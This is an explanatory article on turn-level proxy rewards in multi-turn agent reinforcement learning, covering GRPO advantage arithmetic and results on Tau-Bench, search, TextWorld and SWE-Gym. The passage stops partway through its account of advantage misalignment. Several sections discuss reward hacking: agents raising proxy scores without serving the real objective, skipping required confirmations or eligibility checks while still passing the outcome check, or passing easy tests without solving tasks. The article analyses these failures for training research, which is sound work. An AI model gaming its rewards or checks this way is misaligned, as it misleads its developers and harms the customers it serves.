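# Turn-Level Proxy Rewards in Multi-Turn Agent Training: How They Mislead and How to Fit Them to the Environment

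## What is a proxy reward in the training of a multi-turn agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over several exchanges with a person or a computer system. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Few programs can directly measure what a developer wants from an agent, so training uses a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the intended objective.

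When a customer writes to an airline's customer-service agent to cancel a flight, the agent looks up the booking, checks it against the airline's rules, and then cancels or refuses. The benchmark Tau-Bench simulates this case with a second language model as the customer and a mock booking database for the agent to work on. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on it in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. Under the rules of the second version, Tau2-Bench, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance applies. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted 24 of the 50 airline tasks as calling for a refusal and 26 as calling for some action.

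A turn is one response or action by the agent, together with the reply from the database or the customer. A rollout, or trajectory, is a complete attempt from the first turn to the last. The agent's policy is how it chooses the next action given everything so far; for a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. An outcome reward is given once, at the end, for the result of the whole rollout, while a turn-level reward (also called a step reward or process reward) is given for a single turn.

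### The objective, the check and the turn rewards

The airline's intended objective is for its agent to give customers what the rules allow, by the procedure the rules lay down. The outcome check is a proxy for that objective. It is a program that compares the final state of the database, and any statements the agent had to make, with an answer key. Turn rewards, such as a point for opening the right booking, are proxies for progress towards passing that check.

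The outcome check leaves much of the procedure untested. The agent instructions reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) require the agent to list the details of any change and obtain an explicit yes before it updates the database. An agent that cancels an eligible booking without asking leaves the database in the same state as one that asked. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for a related failure, in which an agent omits a required check but still reaches the correct final state. For example, an agent that never looks at the purchase date still passes if it happens to be right about it.

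Answer keys also contain errors. According to the *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, an agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set have known problems in grading or specification. Some keys, for example, have the agent cancel flights that the rules forbid it to cancel. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the third version of the benchmark changed 29 of the 50 tasks but still handles two tasks that depend on the same clause inconsistently, permitting a workaround in one and refusing it in the other.

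Rewards for individual turns can also diverge from task success. As *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out, the airline rules include two warnings that the booking system does not enforce its own cancellation conditions. A cancellation call can therefore return without an error and still be the mistake that fails the task, so a reward for error-free tool calls would reward that mistake too. A less crude measure is the share of expected actions the agent carried out, which *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) records as an "action reward" alongside the database check. But an agent can complete three of four expected actions and score 75% while leaving out the cancellation the customer asked for.

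### How GRPO turns outcomes into training

The two dominant algorithms in current reinforcement learning on language models are PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Both need an advantage, a signed number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages an action. The textbook definition, given in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is the expected return after taking the action minus the policy's average return from the same situation. PPO estimates that average with a second trained model, the critic, which is often about as large as the agent. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no critic and instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task.

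It works in four steps:

1. The current model attempts one task several times. Modecrua and colleagues used four rollouts per task; *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per mathematics question.
2. The outcome check gives each rollout a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It makes every token the agent wrote in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a rollout with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep a single update from moving the model too far.

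Suppose the customer has no insurance and booked an economy ticket five days ago, and the flight is still running. The agent should refuse to cancel. It refuses in two of four rollouts but gives in and cancels in the other two. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the squared distances add up to 1. Dividing that sum by three, one less than the number of rollouts, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.577. Each success then has an advantage of 0.5 / 0.577, or about +0.87, and each failure about −0.87, the figure Modecrua and colleagues give for a failing rollout. (Dividing by four instead would give +1 and −1.) With only one success among the four, the success would get +1.5 and each failure −0.5, so the rarer result gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude.

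Now suppose the agent cancels in all four rollouts. Every reward is 0, so every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0. The outcome reward then contributes nothing to the update, even if one rollout went wrong only at the last turn. The same happens when all four rollouts succeed. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics with a GRPO variant named DAPO, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

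Such groups are common when a task is hard. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail every rollout in about 66% of groups of four (0.9⁴). Larger groups help, but not on every task. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 rollouts by each of three models on each of 200 Tau2-Bench tasks. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 tasks had mixed outcomes. On the remaining 77 to 106, all 50 rollouts ended the same way, so GRPO would have had no difference in outcome to learn from.

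### Paying for single turns

An outcome reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely, often only at the end. Even when a group has mixed results, plain GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. The agent may have opened the right booking, read the fare conditions correctly and then cancelled against the rules, and all of those turns get an advantage of −0.87. Working out which turns caused the success or failure is the problem of credit assignment, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, Zhang (2026) writes that agent rollouts run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that one wrong tool call at turn 3 can get the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Dense rewards, which arrive at many turns, are the obvious remedy.

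A designer who has such rewards must still decide when to give them. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes terminal, delayed and per-turn delivery. In the earlier example, all four rollouts in the group end in a wrongful cancellation. The designer could add a reward of 0.2 for opening the booking at turn 1, which two of the rollouts do.

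- **Outcome only.** All four rewards are 0 and nothing happens.
- **Everything summed at the end.** The totals are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages +0.87, +0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. Because the advantage covers the whole rollout, training now encourages every turn of the first two, the wrongful cancellation included.
- **Each reward at its own turn.** Opening the booking gets +0.87 and failing to open it −0.87. The cancellation, whose only reward is the outcome, gets 0.

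Summed and per-turn rewards have the same total, so they nominally set the agent the same goal, but they distribute credit differently across turns. The example also shows that normalisation removes the scale of the reward. If the designer had set the turn reward to 0.01 instead of 0.2, the advantages would have been practically the same, so choosing a small turn reward does not by itself weaken its effect on training.

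The turn-level version of GRPO, MT-GRPO (multi-turn GRPO), turns per-turn payment into a formula. At each turn position it takes the rewards that the rollouts of the group earned there, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then adds up these normalised rewards from the current turn onwards and adds the outcome advantage. For rollout i at turn k, out of K turns:

A(i, k) = T(i, k) + T(i, k+1) + … + T(i, K−1) + O(i)

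Here T is the normalised turn reward at a position and O is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the outcome. The last turn has no turn reward and receives only O. The sum leaves out earlier turns because an action cannot influence a reward that came before it. Shen and colleagues prove that dropping such rewards leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and alters only its noise. *DeepSeekMath* earlier used a similar method for steps in a mathematical argument. It also summed the rewards of the following steps, but normalised them over the pooled steps of all answers.

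The table shows an example of a mixed group on the refusal task. The agent receives a reward of 1 at turn 1 for opening the booking and another 1 at turn 2 for telling the customer which condition the booking fails. At turn 3, the agent either refuses to cancel (success) or cancels (failure).

| Rollout | Reward, turn 1 | Reward, turn 2 | Outcome | Advantage, turn 1 | Advantage, turn 2 | Advantage, turn 3 |
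|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2.87 | +2.37 | +0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.87 | +0.37 | +0.87 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | −1.37 | −0.87 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.87 | −1.37 | −0.87 |

For rollout A at turn 1, the sum is 0.5 for opening the booking, which three of the four rollouts did, plus 1.5 for naming the condition, which only A did, plus 0.87 for the outcome. Plain GRPO would have given A and B the same advantage, and likewise C and D. The finer signal can still be wrong, since rollout C correctly opened the booking but its total for that turn is negative. If all four rollouts earn the same reward at a given turn, the term for that turn is zero, as the outcome term is when all four fail.

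Researchers use the name MT-GRPO for two somewhat different procedures. Wei and colleagues discount later terms and sample a fresh group of actions from the same situation at every turn but the last. This makes the comparison fair, but the number of rollouts is the group size raised to the power K−1, so groups of four over ten turns would need 4⁹, or 262,144, rollouts. All rollouts must also have the same number of turns, and Wei and colleagues tested this version with two turns. Modecrua and colleagues, whose conversations can run to 40 turns, take four whole rollouts and compare them position by position without a discount. This requires far fewer rollouts, but turn 5 may be a flight search in one conversation and a cancellation in another, and the formula then ranks two actions that aren't comparable.

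### Why every turn reward is a guess

Designers add turn rewards to get a training signal where the outcome supplies none, and to distinguish between turns that the outcome lumps together. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a search agent has to choose a good query early on, and without feedback on what the query retrieved it may never learn which queries led to correct answers. They measured gains from per-turn rewards on search tasks and a box-pushing puzzle. But the designer has to choose what to reward before knowing what helps. Opening the booking seems worth a reward because an agent that has read the record ought to decide better. Yet failing agents might open the booking just as often as successful ones and then ignore what it contains, or an agent might collect the reward repeatedly by opening bookings nobody asked about. When the reward is given, the outcome check has not settled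 whether opening the booking helped. If every rollout in a group fails, the designer's guess about what helps supplies the only training signal. Zhang accordingly classes critics, process reward models and model judges, which all score single steps, as proxies unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when the agent takes a different action or carries on from that point. One family of turn rewards, potential-based shaping, has been proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but that proof does not cover a point for opening a booking.

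When the proxy is a bad guess, training can raise the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective, which is called reward hacking. The agent need not intend this, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If every possible policy counts, including those that act partly at random, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. Some change of policy would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, but the result does not establish that training will find that change or how much damage would follow.

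*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer can observe. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than that base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, and the two can disagree about the airline agent. Suppose the agent handles 60% of requests as the airline intends before training, 70% halfway through and 62% at the end, while its turn rewards rise throughout. The drop from 70% to 62% makes the turn reward hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Under the *Correlated Proxies* definition, the final agent has not hacked the reward because it still does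 better than the model before training, though it would have if it had ended at 55%.

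## Do turn-level rewards help, and does the answer depend on the environment?

In most direct comparisons, agents trained with turn rewards complete more tasks than agents trained on the outcome alone. The gain ranges from about one percentage point to more than fifteen, but some turn rewards leave the agent no better than it was before training. A comparison isolates the effect of the reward only if the model, the algorithm and the tasks stay the same, and several experiments cited on either side change more than one of these at once.

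### Search agents

The most direct evidence for turn rewards comes from agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Wei, Zeng and colleagues compared terminal, delayed and per-turn reward delivery by training Qwen2.5-7B under each. They ran one experiment with GRPO and one with PPO, using a different kind of turn reward in each.

In the GRPO experiment, a program could check the turn rewards. The agent had two turns, one to search and one to answer a question from the TriviaQA dataset. It could earn up to 0.2 for a search call that ran properly and up to 0.5 for retrieving the answer. A final answer that exactly matched the reference earned 1, with up to 0.2 more for correct formatting. In the PPO experiment, a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the quality of each turn. The agent had up to four turns, and the researchers trained it on two question sets and tested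 it on seven. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Reward | GRPO, turns checked by a program | PPO, turns scored by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.7% | 17.4% |
| Outcome only | 0% | 43.2% |
| Turn rewards added to the outcome at the end | 33.5% | 42.9% |
| Turn rewards paid at their own turn | 50.1% | 44.7% |

The zero in the GRPO column comes from a failed training run. The outcome-only agent ended up making no successful search calls and scored below the untrained model, so the 50-point gap reflects instability more than what a working outcome reward can achieve. Comparing the last two rows is more informative, because both agents could earn the same rewards and only the timing differed. Giving each reward at the turn that earned it added almost 17 points.

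With PPO, the outcome-only agent learned well, and turn rewards added only 1.5 points. The gain was 0.3 to 0.8 points on the three single-fact question sets and 1.0 to 4.2 on the four multi-hop sets, which require combining facts from several searches. Part of the improvement may come from formatting, since a badly formatted answer cannot count as correct. The agent with turn rewards followed the required format in 99.9% of its answers, compared with 89.5% for the outcome-only agent. The outcome-only runs also tended to collapse late in training. Wei, Zeng and colleagues scored collapsed runs at their last stable checkpoint, so the table understates the difference in reliability. They copied the 42.9% from an earlier paper, so that row is less directly comparable than the others.

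Two other turn rewards did worse than no turn reward on the same seven question sets. Outcome-only PPO scored 43.2%, compared with 39.3% for PPR, which scores turns with trained reward models, and 37.3% for StepSearch, which rewards a search for the information it adds. The PPR figure also comes from its own paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap, but adding a turn reward clearly doesn't always help.

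The effect of turn-level rewards also depends on how the algorithm uses them. Wei, Zeng and colleagues split each rollout into separate single-turn training examples, each with its own reward. The resulting agent collected high turn rewards but answered only 29.3% of questions correctly. They suggest that it over-optimised the turn signals at the expense of the final answer. However, much of the poor performance came from the splitting itself, because the agent scored only 33.5% when the examples used only the outcome reward.

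They also report that per-turn rewards gave the best results on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. The agent earned 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for each box on a target and 0.5 for a well-formed turn, and lost 0.1 for each step on which the puzzle remained unsolved. Each puzzle had only one box, so the agent could earn the box reward only when it solved the puzzle. Until then, the turn rewards depended only on formatting and elapsed time, not on whether the box was getting closer to the target.

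Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*. Their search system, M-ASK, has five roles. One role drafts a plan and a first answer, one chooses searches, one summarises the results, one updates a shared set of notes, and one answers from the notes. The same 7-billion-parameter model fills all five roles, with different instructions for each.

During training, the answering role writes a provisional answer after every turn. A program scores it by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and the searching, summarising and updating roles share the change in the score. If the provisional answers score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, those roles receive +0.4 for the first search and −0.1 for the second. These rewards add up to the final score minus the first one, so the roles gain nothing overall by raising the score, lowering it and raising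 it again. Ending the search earns 0, so stopping is the better choice once further searches would lower the score.

When Chen and colleagues replaced these rewards with the final F1 score alone, average F1 fell by 3.91 points on single-hop questions and by 15.23 points on multi-hop questions, from 43.70 to about 28.5. They report these drops as percentages, but they are F1 points. They attribute the larger multi-hop drop to credit assignment. A single-hop question takes few turns, so the final score is informative about each of them, whereas in a longer search every role receives the same score at every turn.

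M-ASK's design partly explains the size of the multi-hop drop. Search-R1, a single-agent system trained only on the outcome, averaged 35.64 on the same questions, about seven points more than M-ASK without its turn rewards. An outcome reward therefore seems to work worse when several roles share it. Chen and colleagues also found that Search-R1 collapsed in 9 of 10 training runs by step 1,000 while M-ASK never did, but the two systems differ in their roles and output length as well as their rewards.

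### What the case for outcome rewards rests on

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents to use websites, does not compare sparse and dense rewards, although it is often mentioned as a counterexample. It trains every version of its agent on a binary outcome reward and lists finer rewards for intermediate steps as a possible extension. Modecrua and colleagues incorrectly cite it as finding that sparse outcome rewards outperform dense ones in web navigation.

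They did show that an outcome reward can be enough. Their tasks come from WebArena-Lite, a benchmark with working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. A rule checks each result, for example by comparing the agent's answer with the expected text or by running a script on the final state of the page. Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, initially solved 6.1% of the 165 test tasks. Behaviour cloning, which trains the model to imitate recorded demonstrations, raised that to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning on the outcome then raised it to 33.9%.

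Most of the better-known rise, from 8.5% to 44.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, came from an earlier system, WebRL. Wei, Yao and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the released version of WebRL, which scores 42.4% in their results table. Their outcome-only training added the last 2.4 points, or about four test tasks.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) later tested turn rewards on the same benchmark in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They split each task into milestones, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether the agent had reached them, and added a reward for each one reached. Their agent, based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, went from 6.4% before training to 43.0% after. That is close to the 44.8% from outcome-only training, but the two papers start from different models and report WebRL scores four points apart, so the figures do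 not show whether milestone rewards did better or worse than an outcome reward alone would have.

Sullivan and Koller (2025) make a more theoretical argument for outcome-only training in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. They prove that GRPO with an outcome reward already assigns different credit to different steps whenever some rollouts in a group begin with exactly the same tokens. In the refusal task, for example, suppose rollouts A, B and C open with an identical booking lookup, D opens differently, and only A and B succeed. The advantages for A, B, C and D are +0.87, +0.87, −0.87 and −0.87.

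The three copies of the lookup occur in the same context, so their updates act on the same probabilities and sum to 0.87 + 0.87 − 0.87 = +0.87, or +0.29 per copy. A step reward equal to the average outcome of the rollouts that begin with the lookup would give the same figure. That average is 2/3, the group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.577, so the result is (0.667 − 0.5) / 0.577 = 0.29. GRPO thus rewards the lookup according to the outcomes that followed it, without a designer having to guess its value.

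The equality is exact only if the loss averages over all tokens in the group, as in the DAPO variant, and the algorithm makes only one update per batch of rollouts. Wei, Yao and colleagues used a loss that averages within each rollout first, so the theorem does not strictly apply to WebAgent-R1. The hidden step reward exists only where rollouts overlap. Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in 99.8% of groups of six rollouts while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

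Agent rollouts may overlap less than that. The environment's replies are part of the context, so the shared prefix of two rollouts ends as soon as a simulated customer words an answer differently. From then on, every turn in a rollout gets the same advantage, as in the usual account of GRPO. The hidden reward also doesn't help when a whole group fails, because the update is still zero.

Sullivan and Koller also identify a flaw in the hidden reward. In their example, three of six rollouts share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The opening's average of 0.33 is below the group mean of 0.42, so GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.22 in each of the three rollouts, discouraging it even though the best rollout in the group began that way. Their remedy divides the update for each token by the number of rollouts that share it. This stops the penalty from multiplying,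 but GRPO still discourages the opening. The change raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 7.4 points in three of four mathematics training set-ups and lowered it slightly in the fourth. They question whether GRPO needs separate step rewards, but they did not test agents or any model larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

### Text games and programming tasks

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the density of the reward while keeping the task and model fixed. They first used TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. The agent reads a description of a room, types commands such as "open box", and wins by completing a short quest. TextWorld can reward intermediate steps as well as the win. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which won 29% of games before this training, at three reward densities.

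They trained with PPO and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). RLOO has no critic and compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts of the same task.

| Average steps per reward | Games won, PPO | Games won, RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 (medium) | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 (densest) | 58% | 55% |

The densest reward beat the sparse one under both PPO and RLOO. The medium-density reward did as well as the densest under RLOO, but under PPO it left the model's performance unchanged from before training. Whether a reward helps can therefore depend on the algorithm, even in the same game. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that RLOO is less sensitive to density because its estimates of the update are unbiased, and they warn that badly designed intermediate rewards add noise. Neither point explains why PPO did worse with the medium-density reward than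 with the denser or sparser one.

Chance may explain part of these differences, because each figure comes from 100 test games and the difference between two figures has a standard error of about seven points. The 12-point drop from sparse to medium rewards is less than two standard errors, while the 17-point gain from sparse to the densest rewards is about two and a half.

The choice of algorithm can matter more than the density of the reward. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a four-step quest in two rooms. The model won 15% of games before training, and 88% after training with PPO, 51% with RLOO and 18% with GRPO. A finding about turn rewards from one of these algorithms may therefore not hold for the others.

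Their second environment was SWE-Gym, in which an agent fixes bugs and adds features in real software projects. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B with GRPO under four rewards:

- **Pass or fail.** The agent earned 1 only if its code passed the full set of tests. The model scored 4.2%, against 4% before training.
- **Share of tests passed.** The score rose to 22%.
- **Tests written by CodeRM-8B**, a model trained to write them. The score was 7.2%.
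- **Tests written by GPT-4.1**, a larger general-purpose model. The score was 9.3%.

Wang and Ammanabrolu call these figures success rates, but they write in their description of the set-up that for SWE-Gym they report the share of tests passed. The 4.2% figure fits that description, because the test set has 25 tasks and the share of tasks solved would have to be a multiple of 4%. The most successful reward therefore measured the same quantity as the evaluation, and the 22% does not mean that the agent fixed 22% of the bugs. An agent could raise its score by passing the easy tests on many tasks without finishing any of them.

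The pass-or-fail reward failed because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. The untrained model fully solved at most 4% of tasks, since the share of tasks fully solved can't exceed the average share of tests passed. If the training tasks were about as hard, at least 85% of groups of four rollouts (0.96⁴) contained no success and produced no update. Rewarding the share of tests passed lets GRPO compare failed attempts. This is better described as a finer outcome reward than as a turn reward, because it grades the agent's code without identifying which turns improved it.

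### Eight conversations with a simulated user

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of using turn rewards across eight environments, which they call gyms. In most gyms, a language model plays a user the agent must talk to. Each gym rewards turns that make measurable progress. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters on five gyms and kept the other three (IntentionGym, TelepathyGym and SearchGym) for testing.

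Their version of GRPO separates two choices. Turn shaping decides what value each turn receives:

- **Naive.** A turn keeps the reward that the gym gave it.
- **Equalized.** Every turn in a rollout gets the same value, as in ordinary GRPO.
- **Reward-to-go.** A turn gets its own reward plus the rewards of later turns, with more distant rewards counting for less.
- **Exponential mapping.** A formula moves rewards from the range 0 to 1 into the range 0.5 to 1, so a turn without a reward still gets 0.5.

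Trajectory scoring is the method of rating the whole rollout, using either a plain sum of its turn rewards or a discounted sum in which early rewards count for more. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, for example, a reward of 1 adds 0.9 to the score at turn 2 but only about 0.39 at turn 10.

Naive shaping made training collapse, so Qian and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. In TelepathyGym, where the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, a good question narrows the possibilities but earns no reward by itself. Qian and colleagues say that such a turn gets an advantage of zero. But their printed formula subtracts the group's average rollout score from the value of the turn, so the advantage is negative whenever that average is above zero. Training would then discourage the questions that lead to the answer.

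The next table shows which of the four remaining combinations scored highest in each gym. All use the discounted score unless marked "plain sum".

| Gym and task | Best with 8B model | Best with 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym: book a trip to suit the user's preferences | Equalized (0.573) | Equalized (0.509) |
| TurtleGym: uncover the hidden twist in a story | Exponential (0.192) | Equalized (0.184) |
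| FunctionGym: work out a hidden rule for numbers | Equalized and reward-to-go (0.423) | Reward-to-go (0.397) |
| TauGym: customer service tasks from Tau-Bench | Equalized, plain sum (0.212) | Equalized (0.200) |
| PersuadeGym: argue the user out of a position | Exponential (0.540) | Reward-to-go (0.579) |
| IntentionGym: find out what a vague request means | Exponential (1.903) | Equalized (1.808) |
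| TelepathyGym: guess what the user is thinking of | Reward-to-go (0.585) | Exponential (0.634) |
| SearchGym: answer questions by searching | Equalized (0.888) | All except plain sum (0.864) |

The best scheme differs from gym to gym, but in most gyms it also differs between the two models, so the table is weak evidence that a particular environment needs a particular scheme. Several test sets are also very small. TelepathyGym has 41 items, and the 8B model's best scheme there beat the next one by one item.

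The averages are more consistent. With both models, equalized shaping scored highest with the discounted score (0.565 and 0.527) and lowest with the plain sum (0.508 and 0.466), although TravelGym dominates these averages because it supplies almost half the test items. Qian and colleagues conclude that scoring the whole rollout well matters more than distinguishing between its turns. The best-scoring scheme uses turn rewards to rate the rollout, then spreads the result evenly across the turns. Wei, Zeng and colleagues found that the opposite worked best for search agents.

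The two findings are compatible if the turn rewards differ in quality. A program that checks whether a search retrieved the answer gives direct evidence about that turn. In UserRL, by contrast, reward-to-go has to infer the value of an unrewarded question from its distance to the next reward, so it undervalues a decisive step that came early. Exponential mapping gives every unrewarded turn the same 0.5, whether the question was insightful or irrelevant. Qian and colleagues suspect that better signals would need to be specific to each environment. Since all four combinations use the turn rewards in the rollout score, their study does not show how an agent trained on a single pass-or-fail result would have done.

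### Which features of the environment seem to matter

The base model's success rate has the clearest effect, because it determines how often an outcome reward gives any signal. In *WebAgent-R1*, a version that skipped behaviour cloning started reinforcement learning at a 6.1% success rate and got slightly worse. Wei, Yao and colleagues suspect that it produced too many malformed actions to earn rewards. The same pattern appears outside language agents. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model that generates videos of puzzle solutions trained for 1,000 steps on a binary reward. Its success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a harder puzzle.

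Demonstrations can also raise a low success rate, so a low rate alone doesn't show that turn rewards are needed. In TextWorld, Wang and Ammanabrolu reached 54% with 1,000 practice games alone and 85% with 60 demonstrations followed by 400 games. Qian and colleagues also found that agents stopped improving early without initial training on example conversations. When some attempts already succeed and others fail, turn rewards have less to add and can do harm. On airline-service tasks, Modecrua and colleagues reached 68% with sparse rewards and 54% with their first dense ones, although about 56% of training rollouts succeeded under either reward.

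Larger gains on multi-hop questions in both search studies suggest that turn-level rewards help more on longer tasks. Agents can also get stuck partway through a long task, and a final score doesn't show where. Wang, Gooding and colleagues found that this happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro in almost half of its attempts on WebArena-Lite. A milestone reward distinguishes an attempt that stalled near the end from one that stalled at the start. But the agent needs enough turns to reach a result worth rewarding. On SWE-Gym, training achieved nothing when the agent could make only 10 tool calls, while the same method brought the score to 22% with 40 calls and a larger context.

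On a long task, the benefit of turn-level rewards still depends on whether the subgoals can be checked. M-ASK compares every provisional answer with the correct one, and the share of tests passed on SWE-Gym comes from running the code. When models wrote the tests instead, less than a third of the improvement remained. Wei, Zeng and colleagues did use a judge successfully, perhaps because judging whether a search was relevant is easier than predicting whether a code change is correct.

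Some checks are reliable but test the wrong thing. For agents that operate phones and websites, the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for matching the recorded correct action at each step. With this reward, the model got better at individual actions but did not learn to combine them to complete a task. Web tasks that ask for several pieces of information have a similar problem. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) found exact matching too sparse to train on, because one wrong field gives the whole answer a score of zero. Partial credit made agents give up less often, but it can also reward incomplete answers unless the scoring checks that every field is present and supported by evidence.

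When subgoals can be checked only roughly, a designer can limit the turn reward's role. *RSPO* (Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, 2026) uses dense rewards to reach successful rollouts that outcome-only training would rarely sample. It then trains the final agent on those rollouts with the outcome reward, so an inaccurate turn reward affects which rollouts the agent learns from but not how training scores them.

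## How can a reward for a useful step make the agent worse?

Looking up a booking is a useful step for an airline agent, but rewarding it can still distort training if failing agents look up bookings as often as successful ones. Modecrua and colleagues ran into this problem on the airline tasks of Tau-Bench, diagnosed it from their training rollouts and proposed a way to reset the rewards. Their diagnosis is only partly convincing, and some of their figures contradict it.

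### The rewards and the result

They trained two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, and had already learned from reasoning transcripts written by another model. Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion parameters and had no such preparation. They trained both models on tasks from the first version of the benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the customer. They tested them on the 50 airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, with four conversations per task and GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The agent always chose its most probable next token during testing (greedy decoding) but sampled more freely during training.

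Each task comes with reference actions, the tool calls that a correct solution makes. The first set of turn rewards followed common sense:

| Kind of turn | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tool call that exactly matches a reference action | 1.0 |
| Call to the right tool with some arguments right | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Other read-only call, such as a booking lookup | 0.3 |
| Other state-changing call, such as a cancellation | 0.1 |
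| Message without a tool call | 0 |
| Call that returns an error | −0.1 |
| Repeated call | −0.2 |

Before training, the larger model completed 58% of the test conversations successfully. It reached 68% after training with sparse rewards but only 54% with these dense ones. The smaller model went from 63.8% to 64.6% with sparse rewards and to 57.3% with dense ones.

### Three explanations

Modecrua and colleagues examined 5,952 rollouts from the dense-reward training and found that the frequency of read-only calls was 50.1% in successful rollouts and 50.0% in failed ones. Rewarding these calls therefore could not steer the agent towards success.

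Their second explanation concerns the advantages. A reward of 0.3 looks like mild encouragement, but the outcome advantage of a failing rollout is about −0.87, and MT-GRPO adds it to the advantages for the turn rewards. On average, read-only calls had a turn advantage of +0.05, which became −0.65 once the outcome was included. Training thus discouraged calls that the designers meant to encourage. Modecrua and colleagues call this advantage misalignment, and they found it for partial matches as well:

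| Kind of turn | Average turn advantage | With the outcome advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Partial match | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Other read-only call | +0.05 | −0.65 |
| Other state-changing call | +0.03 | −1.45 |
| Error | −0.15 | −0.15 |

They do not count the state-changing calls as misaligned, because discouraging them was right. By their count, 98.5% of these calls occurred in failing rollouts.

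The third explanation is that the dense rewards diluted the gradient, the change that training makes to the model's parameters. With dense rewards, 47.5% of the gradient came from turns that fully or partly matched a reference action, and 26.5% came from other read-only and state-changing calls. With sparse rewards, 86.4% came from the matching turns and none from the other calls. Sparse rewards left 27.5% of turns without an update, compared with 11% for dense rewards. Modecrua and colleagues argue that these "dead turns" help because they are routine lookups and messages, so training concentrates on the decisive actions.

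Such dilution can happen because MT-GRPO compares different kinds of actions at the same turn and removes the scale of their rewards. Suppose that at turn 5, two of four rollouts look up a flight and receive a reward of 0.3 each, while the other two ask the customer to confirm a change and receive 0. The lookups get an advantage of +0.87 and the questions get −0.87, which are as large as the advantages for success or failure of the whole task. The average of +0.05 for read-only calls can therefore be low even when individual calls get large positive or negative values.

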